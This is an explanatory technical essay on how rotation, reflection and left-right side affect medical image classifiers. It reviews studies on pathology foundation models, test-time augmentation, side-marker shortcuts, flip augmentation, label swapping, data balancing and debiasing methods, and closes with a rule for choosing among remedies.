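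In *Orientation Normalization of Multi-Stain Skin Tissue Cross-Sections* (2026), Topolnjak, Paulides and colleagues trained networks to predict how far to rotate an image of a skin cross-section to make it upright. They had 10,649 images stained with H&E and 9,731 with immunohistochemical stains, which highlight particular proteins. The best method had an average error of 2.77° on the H&E images and 3.56° on the immunohistochemical ones, close to the level of human annotators. Random guesses would be off by 90° on average.

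The best method divided the circle into classes and chose among them. It may have worked best because an ordinary numerical prediction treats 359° and 1° as far apart, although they are almost the same direction.

Skin sections therefore contain a strong orientation signal that a network can detect. This doesn't imply a left-right signal, because an upright section stays upright when mirrored. Rotating the sections upright would be a useful first step in a mirror test, since the network wouldn't have to handle arbitrary angles. But if each end of the skin sample appeared on the left as often as on the right, the network would still score 50%.

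Rotating a whole section also preserves much of what a pathologist needs, such as a tumour's position relative to the skin's surface. The distance from the surface to the deepest part of the tumour is the same at any angle.

### Averaging over eight views

The D4 group consists of eight operations on a square: rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the same four rotations after a left-right reflection. Performing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the eight, which is part of what makes them a group. Each operation rearranges the pixels of a square patch without changing their values, whereas a 45° rotation requires new pixel values and changes what is in the corners.

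If a classifier gives different scores to these views, developers can average them. For a classifier *f*, the averaged score is

*f*_avg(*x*) = ⅛ Σ *f*(*g*(*x*))

where the sum runs over the eight operations *g*. Rotating or reflecting the patch beforehand only changes the order of the eight scores, so the average stays the same. These are invented tumour scores for one patch:

| View | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
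|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reflected | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Reflected, then rotated | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the original view "tumour". The average score is 0.48, so averaging changes the label to "no tumour". This corrects an error if the patch is healthy and introduces one if it isn't.

Averaging makes any classifier invariant, even when it shouldn't be. If a diagnosis depended on which way cells twist, averaging would remove that information too.

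Developers can also build the symmetry into the network. A D4-equivariant network applies each of its learned filters in all eight orientations, so rotating the patch by a quarter turn only rotates and reorders the filters' responses. If the last stage combines the responses without regard to their order, the final answer doesn't change. Such a network doesn't need to average over views or learn from examples that rotation doesn't affect whether a patch contains a tumour.

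### How rotation changes an embedding

Most current pathology classifiers start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many unlabelled patches. It turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that a much smaller classifier can use. Ideally, the embedding wouldn't depend on how the patch is rotated or flipped.

Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2025), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, tested twelve of these models on patches from 363 slides of kidney cancer. They rotated the patches in steps of 15° and used two measures of change. One was neighbour overlap. For each patch, they found the ten patches with the most similar embeddings, then repeated the search after rotating all the patches by the same angle. The overlap is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

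overlap = (1/*N*) Σ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / 10

Here *N* is the number of patches, and *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the sets of neighbours of patch *i* before and after rotation. The other measure, cosine distance, depends on the angle between a patch's embeddings before and after rotation, and is 0 if they point in the same direction.

The average overlap ranged from 0.53 for the model Virchow, which kept about five of a patch's ten neighbours, to 0.85 for PathDino, which kept eight or nine. Cosine distance ranked the models differently, from 0.016 for Hibou-L to 0.145 for Phikon2. The two measures can disagree because rotation might shift all the embeddings in a similar way, increasing the cosine distance but leaving most neighbours unchanged.

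On both measures, models trained on rotated patches were significantly more stable. This makes sense because their transformer design has no built-in symmetry under rotation. But the comparison isn't controlled, since the models also differ in size and training data. A better test would be to train the same model twice, with and without rotations.

Some of the change also had little to do with orientation. Overlap was lowest at angles such as 45° and 135°, and Elphick and colleagues think this was probably because rotation slightly changed the corners of the patches. They didn't test reflections or measure whether any diagnosis changed.

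### How often the answer changes

In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) tested nine foundation models trained on tissue and six general models trained mostly on everyday photographs. They left each model unchanged, trained a linear classifier on its embeddings, and compared the classifier's accuracy using one view of each patch with its accuracy after averaging all eight views.

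The patches came from four collections. The hardest, TCGA-UT, had 31 classes of tissue from various organs. Two others showed colorectal tissue, one with a correction for differences in stain colour and one without. The fourth contained two kinds of colorectal polyp. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, however many patches it has.

| | Tissue models | General models |
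|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one view, TCGA-UT | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| Gain from eight views, TCGA-UT | 0.50 points | 1.98 points |
| Gain from eight views, average of all four collections | 0.30 points | 1.28 points |
| Answers unchanged by averaging, all four collections | 97.0% | 91.2% |
| Average similarity of a patch's eight embeddings | 0.953 | 0.942 |

Averaging improved accuracy in 50 of the 60 combinations of model and collection. Overall, it corrected 1.6 wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong. The weakest general model gained 3.23 points on TCGA-UT, while the strongest tissue model gained 0.25.

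Chen and colleagues also trained a D4-equivariant network. As expected, its average gain was zero to two decimal places, but it gained or lost nearly 0.2 points on individual collections. A perfectly invariant network couldn't gain or lose any, so some small asymmetry must have remained, perhaps from rounding or from how the network shrinks images.

### Movement and margin

The last row of the table is surprising. The tissue models' answers were much more stable than those of the general models, but their embeddings moved almost as much when the patch did. (The similarity is 1 if all eight embeddings point in the same direction.)

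The explanation is the distance between an embedding and the classifier's decision boundary. A linear classifier divides the space of embeddings into regions, one for each diagnosis. Chen and colleagues call the distance from a patch's embedding to the boundary with the second most likely diagnosis its margin, *m*. They also measured the spread, *s*, which is how much the eight embeddings vary in the direction across that boundary, and calculated the ratio

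*r* = *m*/*s*

Suppose two patches both have a spread of 1. One lies 0.5 from the boundary, so its ratio is 0.5, and some of its eight views may well fall on the other side. The other lies 5 from the boundary, so the same spread is very unlikely to change its diagnosis.

On TCGA-UT, the ratio was below 1 for 9.9% of patches with the tissue models and 33.9% with the general ones. Across all four collections, the ratio distinguished patches whose answers changed from patches whose answers stayed the same with an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.947 for the margin alone. The similarity of the eight embeddings had an AUC of 0.568, barely above chance.

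This result follows partly from the arithmetic. Averaging a linear classifier's raw scores gives the same answer as classifying the average of the eight embeddings, so an answer can change only if that average lies across a boundary from the original embedding. Patches that start near a boundary are therefore bound to change more often. The experiment also showed that the amount of movement was nearly useless for predicting a change, even when measured in the direction across the boundary, where the spread had an AUC of 0.586.

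### No gain for whole slides

Because a doctor needs a diagnosis for the patient rather than for a single patch, Chen and colleagues tested networks that combine all the patches of a slide, weighting some more heavily than others. They averaged each patch's eight embeddings before combining the patches.

Averaging made no measurable difference. For lymph-node slides, tests of six foundation and general models gave a 95% confidence interval that excluded a change in AUC of more than 0.003 in either direction. For prostate biopsies, a score for agreement with the correct grades was 0.901 with averaging and 0.905 without it.

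Combining hundreds or thousands of patches already evens out most of the small changes caused by rotation and reflection. Averaging would have changed the answer for only about 0.1% of patches. The network gave these patches some of the highest weights, but there were too few of them to affect the slide's result.

### Where the two studies disagree

Elphick and colleagues found that training with rotations made embeddings more stable. Chen and colleagues expected the flips and rotations used to train tissue models to have this effect, but found that those models' embeddings changed about as much as the general models' did. Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Elphick and colleagues compared tissue models trained with and without rotations, while Chen and colleagues averaged all nine of their tissue models together, which could have hidden differences among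 them.

The transformations differed too. Chen and colleagues included reflections and left out the intermediate angles at which the corners of a patch change.

The more important disagreement is over whether a stable embedding matters. Elphick and colleagues suggest that it could make models more reliable, whereas Chen and colleagues say it is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable answers. Chen and colleagues are right that it isn't necessary, since a large margin can also keep the answer the same. But their claim that it isn't sufficient holds only for approximate stability, where a small change in the embedding can still cross a nearby decision boundary. If the eight embeddings are identical, the classifier must give eight identical answers, which is why their equivariant network barely benefited from averaging.

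Virchow, one of six tissue models in both studies, had the lowest neighbour overlap in the first study. In the second, averaging raised its accuracy by only 0.31 points across the four collections, almost exactly the average for tissue models. Chen and colleagues also tried a classifier that labels a patch from its ten most similar training patches. The tissue models' average gain with this classifier ranged from −0.14 to 0.32 points, depending on the collection. A likely explanation is that when a patch's neighbours change, the new ones usually have the same diagnosis as the old ones.

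The second study is the better guide for diagnosis because it measured the models' answers. Changes in embeddings may matter more for other uses, such as searching an archive for the patches most similar to a given one.

### Why neither study measures asymmetry in tissue

Both studies assume that orientation is irrelevant and treat any change in the output as a flaw in the model. Their results would therefore look much the same whether or not the tissue was symmetric.

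Comparing a network's outputs for patches and their mirror images doesn't reliably show whether a slide collection is asymmetric. A network without built-in mirror symmetry may give a patch and its reflection very different embeddings even if both are equally common in the collection, which could wrongly suggest that the tissue is asymmetric. A D4-equivariant network with an invariant final stage would give the same answers before and after reflection even if every gland in the collection twisted clockwise, so the comparison would not detect that asymmetry.

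The gains in accuracy are slightly more informative. If the direction of twist were an important sign of disease and the classifier had learned it, averaging should have made diagnoses less accurate. Chen and colleagues found few losses, and the tissue models' losses were small and mostly in the smallest test collection. This is evidence against a strong effect in these collections, but it doesn't rule out a weak one, because averaging also reduces random errors, which could outweigh the loss of a little useful information.

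Looking at reflections separately doesn't help either. Using only the original view, the left-right flip, the up-down flip and both flips together gave about three-quarters of the full gain on TCGA-UT. But each extra view usually adds less than the one before, so the first four should provide most of the gain even in perfectly symmetric tissue. The result therefore doesn't show that reflections matter more than rotations.

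A dataset mirror test needs a network that can distinguish an image from its reflection, which is nearly the opposite of what suits diagnosis. A D4-invariant network gives the same output for both, so it would score exactly 50% even on photographs full of text. A foundation model trained to ignore flips might also miss a faint asymmetry.

Pathology offers an unusually good way to separate the effects of the tissue from those of the equipment. In the eye studies, researchers mirrored the images with software, which also reversed any trace left by the camera. A pathology laboratory can mirror the tissue physically by mounting alternate sections from the same block with opposite faces up. A network could then learn to tell the two groups apart, and the scanner's traces would be in the same place in both. To rule out differences in handling, such as folds that are more common when a technician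 turns a section over, the laboratory could turn every section over once and half of them a second time.

### What slides reveal about their origin

Slides can contain a lot of information besides signs of disease. For *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021) collected 427 slides of melanoma, a skin cancer, from five German institutes, one slide per patient. They trained separate copies of ResNet-50 to identify four properties unrelated to the intended diagnosis.

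| Property | Balanced accuracy for whole slides | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 48 or under, or over 78 | 87.5% | 50% |
| Year of preparation, for pairs two years apart | 56.1% to 83.5% | 50% |
| Institute, out of four | 97.9% | 25% |
| Scanner, out of two | 100% | 50% |

The scanner result is the clearest. The researchers scanned the same 54 slides on both machines and adjusted the images to the same resolution, so the tissue can't explain the difference. They compared the institutes using only slides scanned on the same type of machine, so they attribute that result mainly to how each laboratory cuts, fixes, stains and mounts its tissue. Differences between the institutes' patients may also have contributed.

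As with the hospital markers on chest radiographs, these results don't show that a diagnostic classifier would use the signals. It would be likely to use them if one institute supplied most of the slides with a particular diagnosis.

Making a classifier invariant to rotation and reflection wouldn't prevent this, because a laboratory's stain colour is the same in all eight rotated and reflected views. In Chen and colleagues' study, the tissue models' average accuracy on colorectal patches was about 7 points lower without stain colour correction. Averaging over the eight views recovered only 0.3 points. Staining differences are evidently a much bigger problem for these models than orientation.

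Schmitt and colleagues tested four properties, but not orientation or the tissue's position on the slide. Either could plausibly reveal which laboratory prepared a slide. One laboratory might habitually mount skin with its surface towards the slide's label, while another mounts it facing away. A network that analyses a reduced image of the whole slide could use this difference, but one that analyses small patches in random orientations couldn't easily do so. Researchers could check by measuring the angle of every skin section with a program like the one Topolnjak and colleagues developed, then testing whether the angle alone predicts the laboratory or the diagnosis.

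## How can a classifier ignore side without losing it where it matters?

Rotating and reflecting tissue patches does little harm because the patches have no correct orientation. In a radiograph or an eye photograph, the same operations can remove a shortcut but also information that a clinician needs. How much harm each remedy does depends on what the classifier has to report.

### Flip augmentation

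Flip augmentation mirrors each training image at random, usually half of the time, and keeps its label. Suppose 450 of 500 arthritic knees are left knees, but only 50 of 500 healthy ones are. With random mirroring, about 250 knees in each group look like left knees on any pass through the data, so the direction a knee faces no longer predicts arthritis. The method adds very little computation and needs no extra labels.

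Mirroring works only on cues that a reflection reverses, so many marker shortcuts remain. A camera notch that lies on the same side as the optic disc in right eyes and on the opposite side in left eyes also remains a usable cue, because mirroring moves the notch and the disc together.

The harm from random flips is clearest when the classifier's task is to identify the side. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep-Learning-Based Semantic Labeling for 2D Mammography*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell left breasts from right ones, using 3,034 digitised film mammograms from which they had cropped the markers. The network's AUC was 0.74 with random flips (the abstract gives 0.75) and 0.93 without them. The heatmaps for the network trained without flips highlighted the curved outline of the breast, which points in opposite directions on the two sides.

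Yi and colleagues say that their results don't explain why removing the flips helped. It may have helped because a mirrored left breast looks like a right breast, but the training program still labelled it "left". If the two breasts were exact mirror images and the program flipped half of the images, every picture would appear with both labels equally often, and no network could do better than 0.5.

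The first network's 0.74 is harder to explain. The network may have found a real difference between left and right breasts, or a trace of the film or scanner that flipping didn't remove. It may also have recognised some patients, since the images came from 2,620 women and the paper doesn't mention keeping each woman's images together when splitting the data. Or its answers may have drifted from one training pass to the next, and the researchers kept a version that happened to score well. The second network's 0.93 is also lower than one might expect for such an easy task. The random rotations used to train both networks may explain this, since a half turn can reverse the direction a breast points, but the paper doesn't give the range of the rotations.

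### Changing the label with the image

Flipping images during training need not harm a classifier that identifies side, as long as the training program also swaps the label, so that a mirrored "left breast" becomes a "right breast". For mammograms, this is the only consistent way to use flips. For chest and abdominal images, the label can be either swapped or kept, because the images contain other clues to side. Yi and colleagues point out that the liver still shows which side is which after a flip.

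Suppose a patient has a pneumothorax in the left lung. In a correctly displayed radiograph, that lung is on the right of the picture, beside the tip of the heart. The two ways of labelling the mirrored copy teach the network different meanings of "left":

| Label after mirroring | What "left" comes to mean | Images it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stays "left" | The lung beside the tip of the heart | Correctly displayed images of patients with situs inversus |
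| Becomes "right" | The lung on the right of the picture | Mirrored images of ordinary patients |

AnatomiX and RadVLM seemed to differ in the same way. A hospital that often stores mirrored files might prefer the first meaning, and one with reliable displays should prefer the second.

A developer can also enforce the swap after training, by running the network on an image *x* and its reflection *T*(*x*) and combining the scores:

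*g*_left(*x*) = ½ [*f*_left(*x*) + *f*_right(*T*(*x*))]

*g*_right(*x*) = ½ [*f*_right(*x*) + *f*_left(*T*(*x*))]

Suppose the scores for left and right are 0.85 and 0.05 on the original, and 0.15 and 0.75 on the reflection. Averaging each score on the original with the opposite side's score on the reflection gives 0.80 for left and 0.10 for right. Starting from the reflection instead gives 0.10 for left and 0.80 for right, so the answers swap exactly. This is similar to averaging predictions for a tissue patch over eight views. It makes the answers consistent but not necessarily correct, and it doubles the computing time.

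### Side standardisation

Side standardisation mirrors every image of one side so that all the images look like the other side. The diagnostic network then needs to learn each sign of disease in only one direction. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Detection of Supraspinatus Tendon Pathologies Using a Hierarchical Deep Learning Model*, used it on MRI scans of 1,192 shoulders to look for damage to a tendon that runs over the top of the joint. The side was sometimes missing from the electronic record or inconsistent with the image, so they trained a network to predict it. They report mirroring the scans of the 406 shoulders that the network classified as left.

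The side network was right about 238 of the 239 shoulders in the main test set and all 89 from other hospitals. But standardisation barely improved the diagnosis. For a network that separates intact tendons from inflamed or partly torn ones, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) was 0.815 without mirroring and 0.826 with it. The second figure matches the network's result on 137 test patients, 47 of whom had a damaged tendon. One more correct answer among those 47 would raise balanced accuracy by 0.011, so a single patient could account for the whole gain.

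Mirroring the right eyes had a similarly uncertain benefit in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, the retinal study that predicted patients' sex. It raised the AUC on two test sets, from 0.645 to 0.676 and from 0.760 to 0.785, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Neither study compared standardisation with ordinary flip augmentation, which is simpler and doesn't require knowing the side.

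The side network made one error, mistaking a right shoulder for a left one. Mirroring such a shoulder makes it look like a left shoulder, which is rare or absent in the diagnostic network's training data. Suppose the diagnostic network is right 84% of the time on correctly oriented shoulders and 50% on wrongly oriented ones. With one side error in 239, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.14 percentage points, even though diagnoses for the affected patients would be right only half the time. Developers should therefore examine these patients individually. The shoulder study counts how errors pass from one diagnostic network to the next, but leaves out errors in side.

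It's also unclear whether the study mirrored any shoulder wrongly. The researchers manually labeled 406 shoulders as left, and the study reports the same number as predicted left. Since the network classified at least one right shoulder as left, the totals would match only if it had also classified a left shoulder in the training set as right. The researchers may instead have used the manual labels to decide which scans to mirror, in which case the diagnostic results don't show the effect of a wrong prediction.

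Predicting the side from the image works better than reading it from the record when software has stored a scan mirrored. A mirrored left shoulder looks like a right one, so the side network correctly leaves it as it is for the diagnostic network. A program that used the record's correct "left" would mirror the scan again, making it look like a left shoulder. The predicted side describes how the shoulder looks, not necessarily which shoulder it is, so it shouldn't go into the patient's report without a check. If the program mirrors a scan, it also has to mirror any heatmap or lesion outline back before a clinician sees it.

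**When the sides are not mirror images.** Standardisation removes side completely only if a mirrored left image is indistinguishable from a right one. If traces of the equipment reveal which images were mirrored, as may have happened in the eye studies, standardisation could replace an obvious cue to side with one nobody can see. The classifier could still use that cue to predict disease if most of the diseased eyes in the collection were left eyes.

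Developers can check whether standardised images still reveal their original side by training a separate network to identify the mirrored ones. If the network succeeds, they can balance the diagnoses across the two sides so that knowing the side no longer helps predict them. If real anatomical differences between the sides matter, they could also give the classifier the original side as an input, but only after checking that side and disease aren't artificially linked in the training data.

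### Repairing images and records

The most direct fix is to cover or crop out the marker, but someone has to notice it first. Covering the labels slightly improved the limb classifier, whereas cropping didn't help the COVID-19 networks, which apparently had many other cues. Removing the marker also removes the information needed to report a side or recognise situs inversus. A program can keep this information by reading the marker first, storing the side separately, and giving the diagnostic network an image without the marker.

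Balancing leaves the images unchanged and breaks the link between cue and disease. In the knee example, the four groups contain 450, 50, 50 and 450 images. A developer can give each image the weight

*w* = *N* / (4*n*)

where *N* is the total number of images and *n* is the number in its group. Images in the large groups get a weight of 0.56 and those in the small groups a weight of 5, so each group counts as 250 images. Repeating the rare images during training has nearly the same effect.

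Müller and Berens tested repetition on chest radiographs in which they had linked fluid around the lungs to the patient's sex, with 95% of the training images following the pattern. The AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.88 on test images without the link, and from 0.46 to 0.84 on images with the link reversed. They didn't test side markers, but the procedure would be the same for any cue recorded for every image.

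Balancing becomes difficult when there are several cues. Two diagnoses, two sides, two marker states (present or missing) and five hospitals make 40 groups. A collection of 1,000 images would average 25 per group, and some groups would probably be empty. A network trained repeatedly on a few rare images may also memorise them. Balancing also removes real differences in how often a disease occurs on each side, so a network trained on balanced data would underestimate how often congenital diaphragmatic hernia occurs on the left unless its developers corrected the scores afterwards.

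Balancing also depends on accurate records. Two radiologists checked the records for the body-part study by Mitsuyama and colleagues and changed the body-part entry for 3.9% of radiographs at one institution and 12.8% at another. They also changed the projection entry for 3.3% of chest radiographs. The team then trained one network to identify the body part and another to identify the projection and rotation of a chest image. To teach rotation, they turned training images by a random multiple of 90°, so they knew the correct answer without labelling by hand.

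According to Healthcare in Europe's *AI labeling in radiology*, the second network was 98.5% accurate for projection and 99.3% for rotation. Whether it can correct records automatically depends on how common errors are. Suppose 330 of 10,000 images have the wrong projection entry, and the network is equally accurate whether the entry is right or wrong. It would flag about 325 of the wrong entries and 145 of the correct ones, so roughly seven in ten flagged entries would be wrong. If only 10 of the 10,000 images were turned the wrong way, it would flag about 10 real errors and 70 correct images. A person should therefore review the flagged images.

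Neither network checks side. A check could compare the marker's letter, the record entry, and the side suggested by the anatomy. If the marker and the record agree but the heart appears on the unexpected side, a person should decide what to do, because automatically flipping the image could hide situs inversus.

### Training on lesion outlines

Some training methods are meant to work even if nobody has identified the shortcut. One is to train the network on outlines or boxes that radiologists have drawn around lesions. If the network has to locate pneumonia as well as detect it, training penalizes it for highlighting a marker in the corner of the image.

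Luyang Luo and his collaborators studied this question in *Rethinking annotation granularity for overcoming shortcuts in deep learning-based radiograph diagnosis* (2022). Luo, Huang and colleagues later wrote in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) that the earlier work showed quantitatively that classifiers could learn patterns other than signs of disease. They also cited Viviano and collaborators, who found that networks could learn unwanted features outside the lungs even when training restricted them to masks of the disease.

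Outlines make a network less likely to rely on a shortcut but don't rule it out. A network might locate a faint shadow correctly and still use the marker to decide whether it is pneumonia. Drawing outlines also takes a radiologist far longer than ticking a box for the diagnosis, and some diseases have no clear boundary.

### The biased council

The 2024 method deliberately trains part of the system to rely on the shortcut. This part, the biased council, is a set of classifiers trained with a loss function that favours images they already classify well. If an obvious cue matches the diagnosis in most images, the council learns the cue and misclassifies the exceptions. A second network is trained at the same time to agree with the council when the council is right and disagree when it is wrong.

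If *c* is the probability that the council gives the correct label and *d* is the probability that the second network gives it, the second network's loss for one image is

−*c* ln *d* − λ(1 − *c*) ln[*d*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *d*)]

The first term rewards agreement and the second rewards disagreement, with λ setting the balance. For a patient with an untreated pneumothorax and no chest drain, a council that relies on drains might give the correct label a probability of only 0.10, so the second term has a weight of 0.90λ. Because there are only two possible labels, a model that disagrees with the wrong one must give the correct one. The method therefore puts extra weight on patients who don't fit the shortcut, without requiring anyone to label them as exceptions.

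Luo and colleagues mention the COVID-19 side markers as an example of the problem, but none of their seven tests includes a side marker. These are the AUCs for the main settings, alongside a rival method that uses a label for the shortcut on every training image:

| Shortcut | Ordinary training | Biased council | Rival with shortcut labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the image, 99% of training images fit | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
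| Source of the image, 90% fit | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Patient's sex, first training set | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Patient's sex, second training set | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Chest drain | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Patient's age | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The council helped most when ordinary training did worst. Of these cues, a chest drain is probably the most like a side marker, since both are small, distinct objects, but the council helped only slightly with drains. For pneumothorax without a drain, the AUC rose from 0.753 to 0.770, but results varied by about that much between repeated runs.

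The method also needs some knowledge of the shortcut. The second network trains without shortcut labels, but the researchers chose the final version by its performance on a validation set. In the tests of source and sex, they had balanced that set by the shortcut, which required knowing what it was. The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 300 across the seven tests, so a hospital would have to choose its own value. If the hospital didn't know the shortcut, its validation images would probably contain it too, and the choice might favour a version that still relies on it.

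### Separating disease from the cue

Müller and Berens compared several methods that separate the disease from a known cue inside the network. The network turns each image into an embedding of four numbers, two for predicting the disease and two for predicting the cue, in this case the patient's sex. Training penalizes the network if the two halves are statistically related. One penalty uses distance correlation, which is zero only if the halves are independent. Another estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one half reduces uncertainty about the other.

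The researchers then tested how well another classifier could predict the patient's sex from the half meant for disease. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Training method | AUC for fluid, link reversed | Sex read correctly from the disease half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% |
| Balancing | 0.84 | 67% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.85 | 54% |
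| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% |

After balancing alone, the disease half still contained a fair amount of information about sex, but diagnosis was almost as good as with the best methods. A classifier can evidently hold a cue in its embedding without depending on it much, so a developer may not have to remove all information about side to get a reliable diagnosis.

Distance correlation probably failed on its own because the penalty conflicts with the training data. If disease and sex go together in 95% of the images, a half that described disease perfectly and a half that described sex perfectly would also be related, so the penalty would discourage the correct solution. Balancing removes that conflict. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the mutual information penalty worked without balancing.

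In a second test, the cue was a faint filter applied to OCT scans of the retina, more like a processing trace than a marker. With the link reversed, the AUC was 0.74 after ordinary training, 0.90 after balancing, and 0.98 after balancing with distance correlation. Adding distance correlation may therefore be worth the extra effort for cues spread across the whole image. All of these methods require a label for the cue on every training image. For a side marker, that could mean recording its presence and style as well as its letter.

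### Side information in foundation models

A classifier built on a foundation model inherits the way that model handles side. Some foundation models are trained to produce similar embeddings for two altered copies of the same image. If one copy may be mirrored and the other not, training rewards the model for ignoring the difference. If the embeddings of an image and its mirror image end up identical, no classifier added later can use them to distinguish a left breast from its mirror image. The embedding of a chest image could still record whether a pneumothorax is on the same side as the tip of the heart.

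In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues studied what happens to a classifier when a developer replaces the foundation model it was built on. To study side, they used 50,000 bedside chest radiographs of 11,475 patients from a hospital in Aachen, Germany, with labels for the presence, severity and side of each finding. They calculated a linear mapping that converts the new model's embeddings into the old model's format, then applied the old classifier to the converted embeddings.

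In tests on six other collections, classifiers that detect 14 findings lost no accuracy on average when the researchers calculated the mapping from up to 25,000 unlabelled images. In the Aachen images, classifiers for severity also kept their performance, but classifiers for side kept most, not all, of theirs. A developer who checked only whether the program still detected pneumothorax could therefore miss that it had become worse at identifying which lung was affected.

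The cause of this loss is not established. Some models may ignore side because they were trained on flipped images, or they may preserve too little detail about position. The information could also be present in both models but arranged in a way that a linear mapping converts poorly. To separate these explanations, researchers could train the same model with and without flips, then train a new side classifier on each version's embeddings.

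Before using a foundation model in a program that reports side, a developer can check whether the model's embeddings distinguish left from right. The developer selects images with a finding on only one side, trains a small classifier on the embeddings to name that side, and tests it on new patients. If the classifier performs near chance while a network trained directly on the images does well, the foundation model is unsuitable for reporting side.

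### A rule for choosing

The choice of remedy depends on what should happen to the correct answer when someone mirrors the image.

| Correct answer after a reflection | Example | Suitable training | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Is there a fracture in this wrist? | Flips with unchanged labels, side standardisation, or an equivariant network with an invariant final stage | Assuming that flips also remove marker shortcuts |
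| Swaps | Which lung has collapsed? | Flips with swapped labels, or no flips | Embeddings that ignore reflection |
| Changes in another way | Is the heart on the usual side? How likely is a hernia, given its side? | No flips, with balancing or correction if the data exaggerate a side preference | Averaging the scores of an image and its reflection |

The rule applies to each answer separately. A chest program might report whether there is a pneumothorax, which lung it is in, and whether the patient has dextrocardia. When the training program mirrors an image, it can keep the first label, swap the second, and leave the third out of the loss for that image. The parts of the network shared by all three answers still learn from mirrored images, so the developer should test the dextrocardia answer on real patients and train a separate network for it if mirroring has made it worse.
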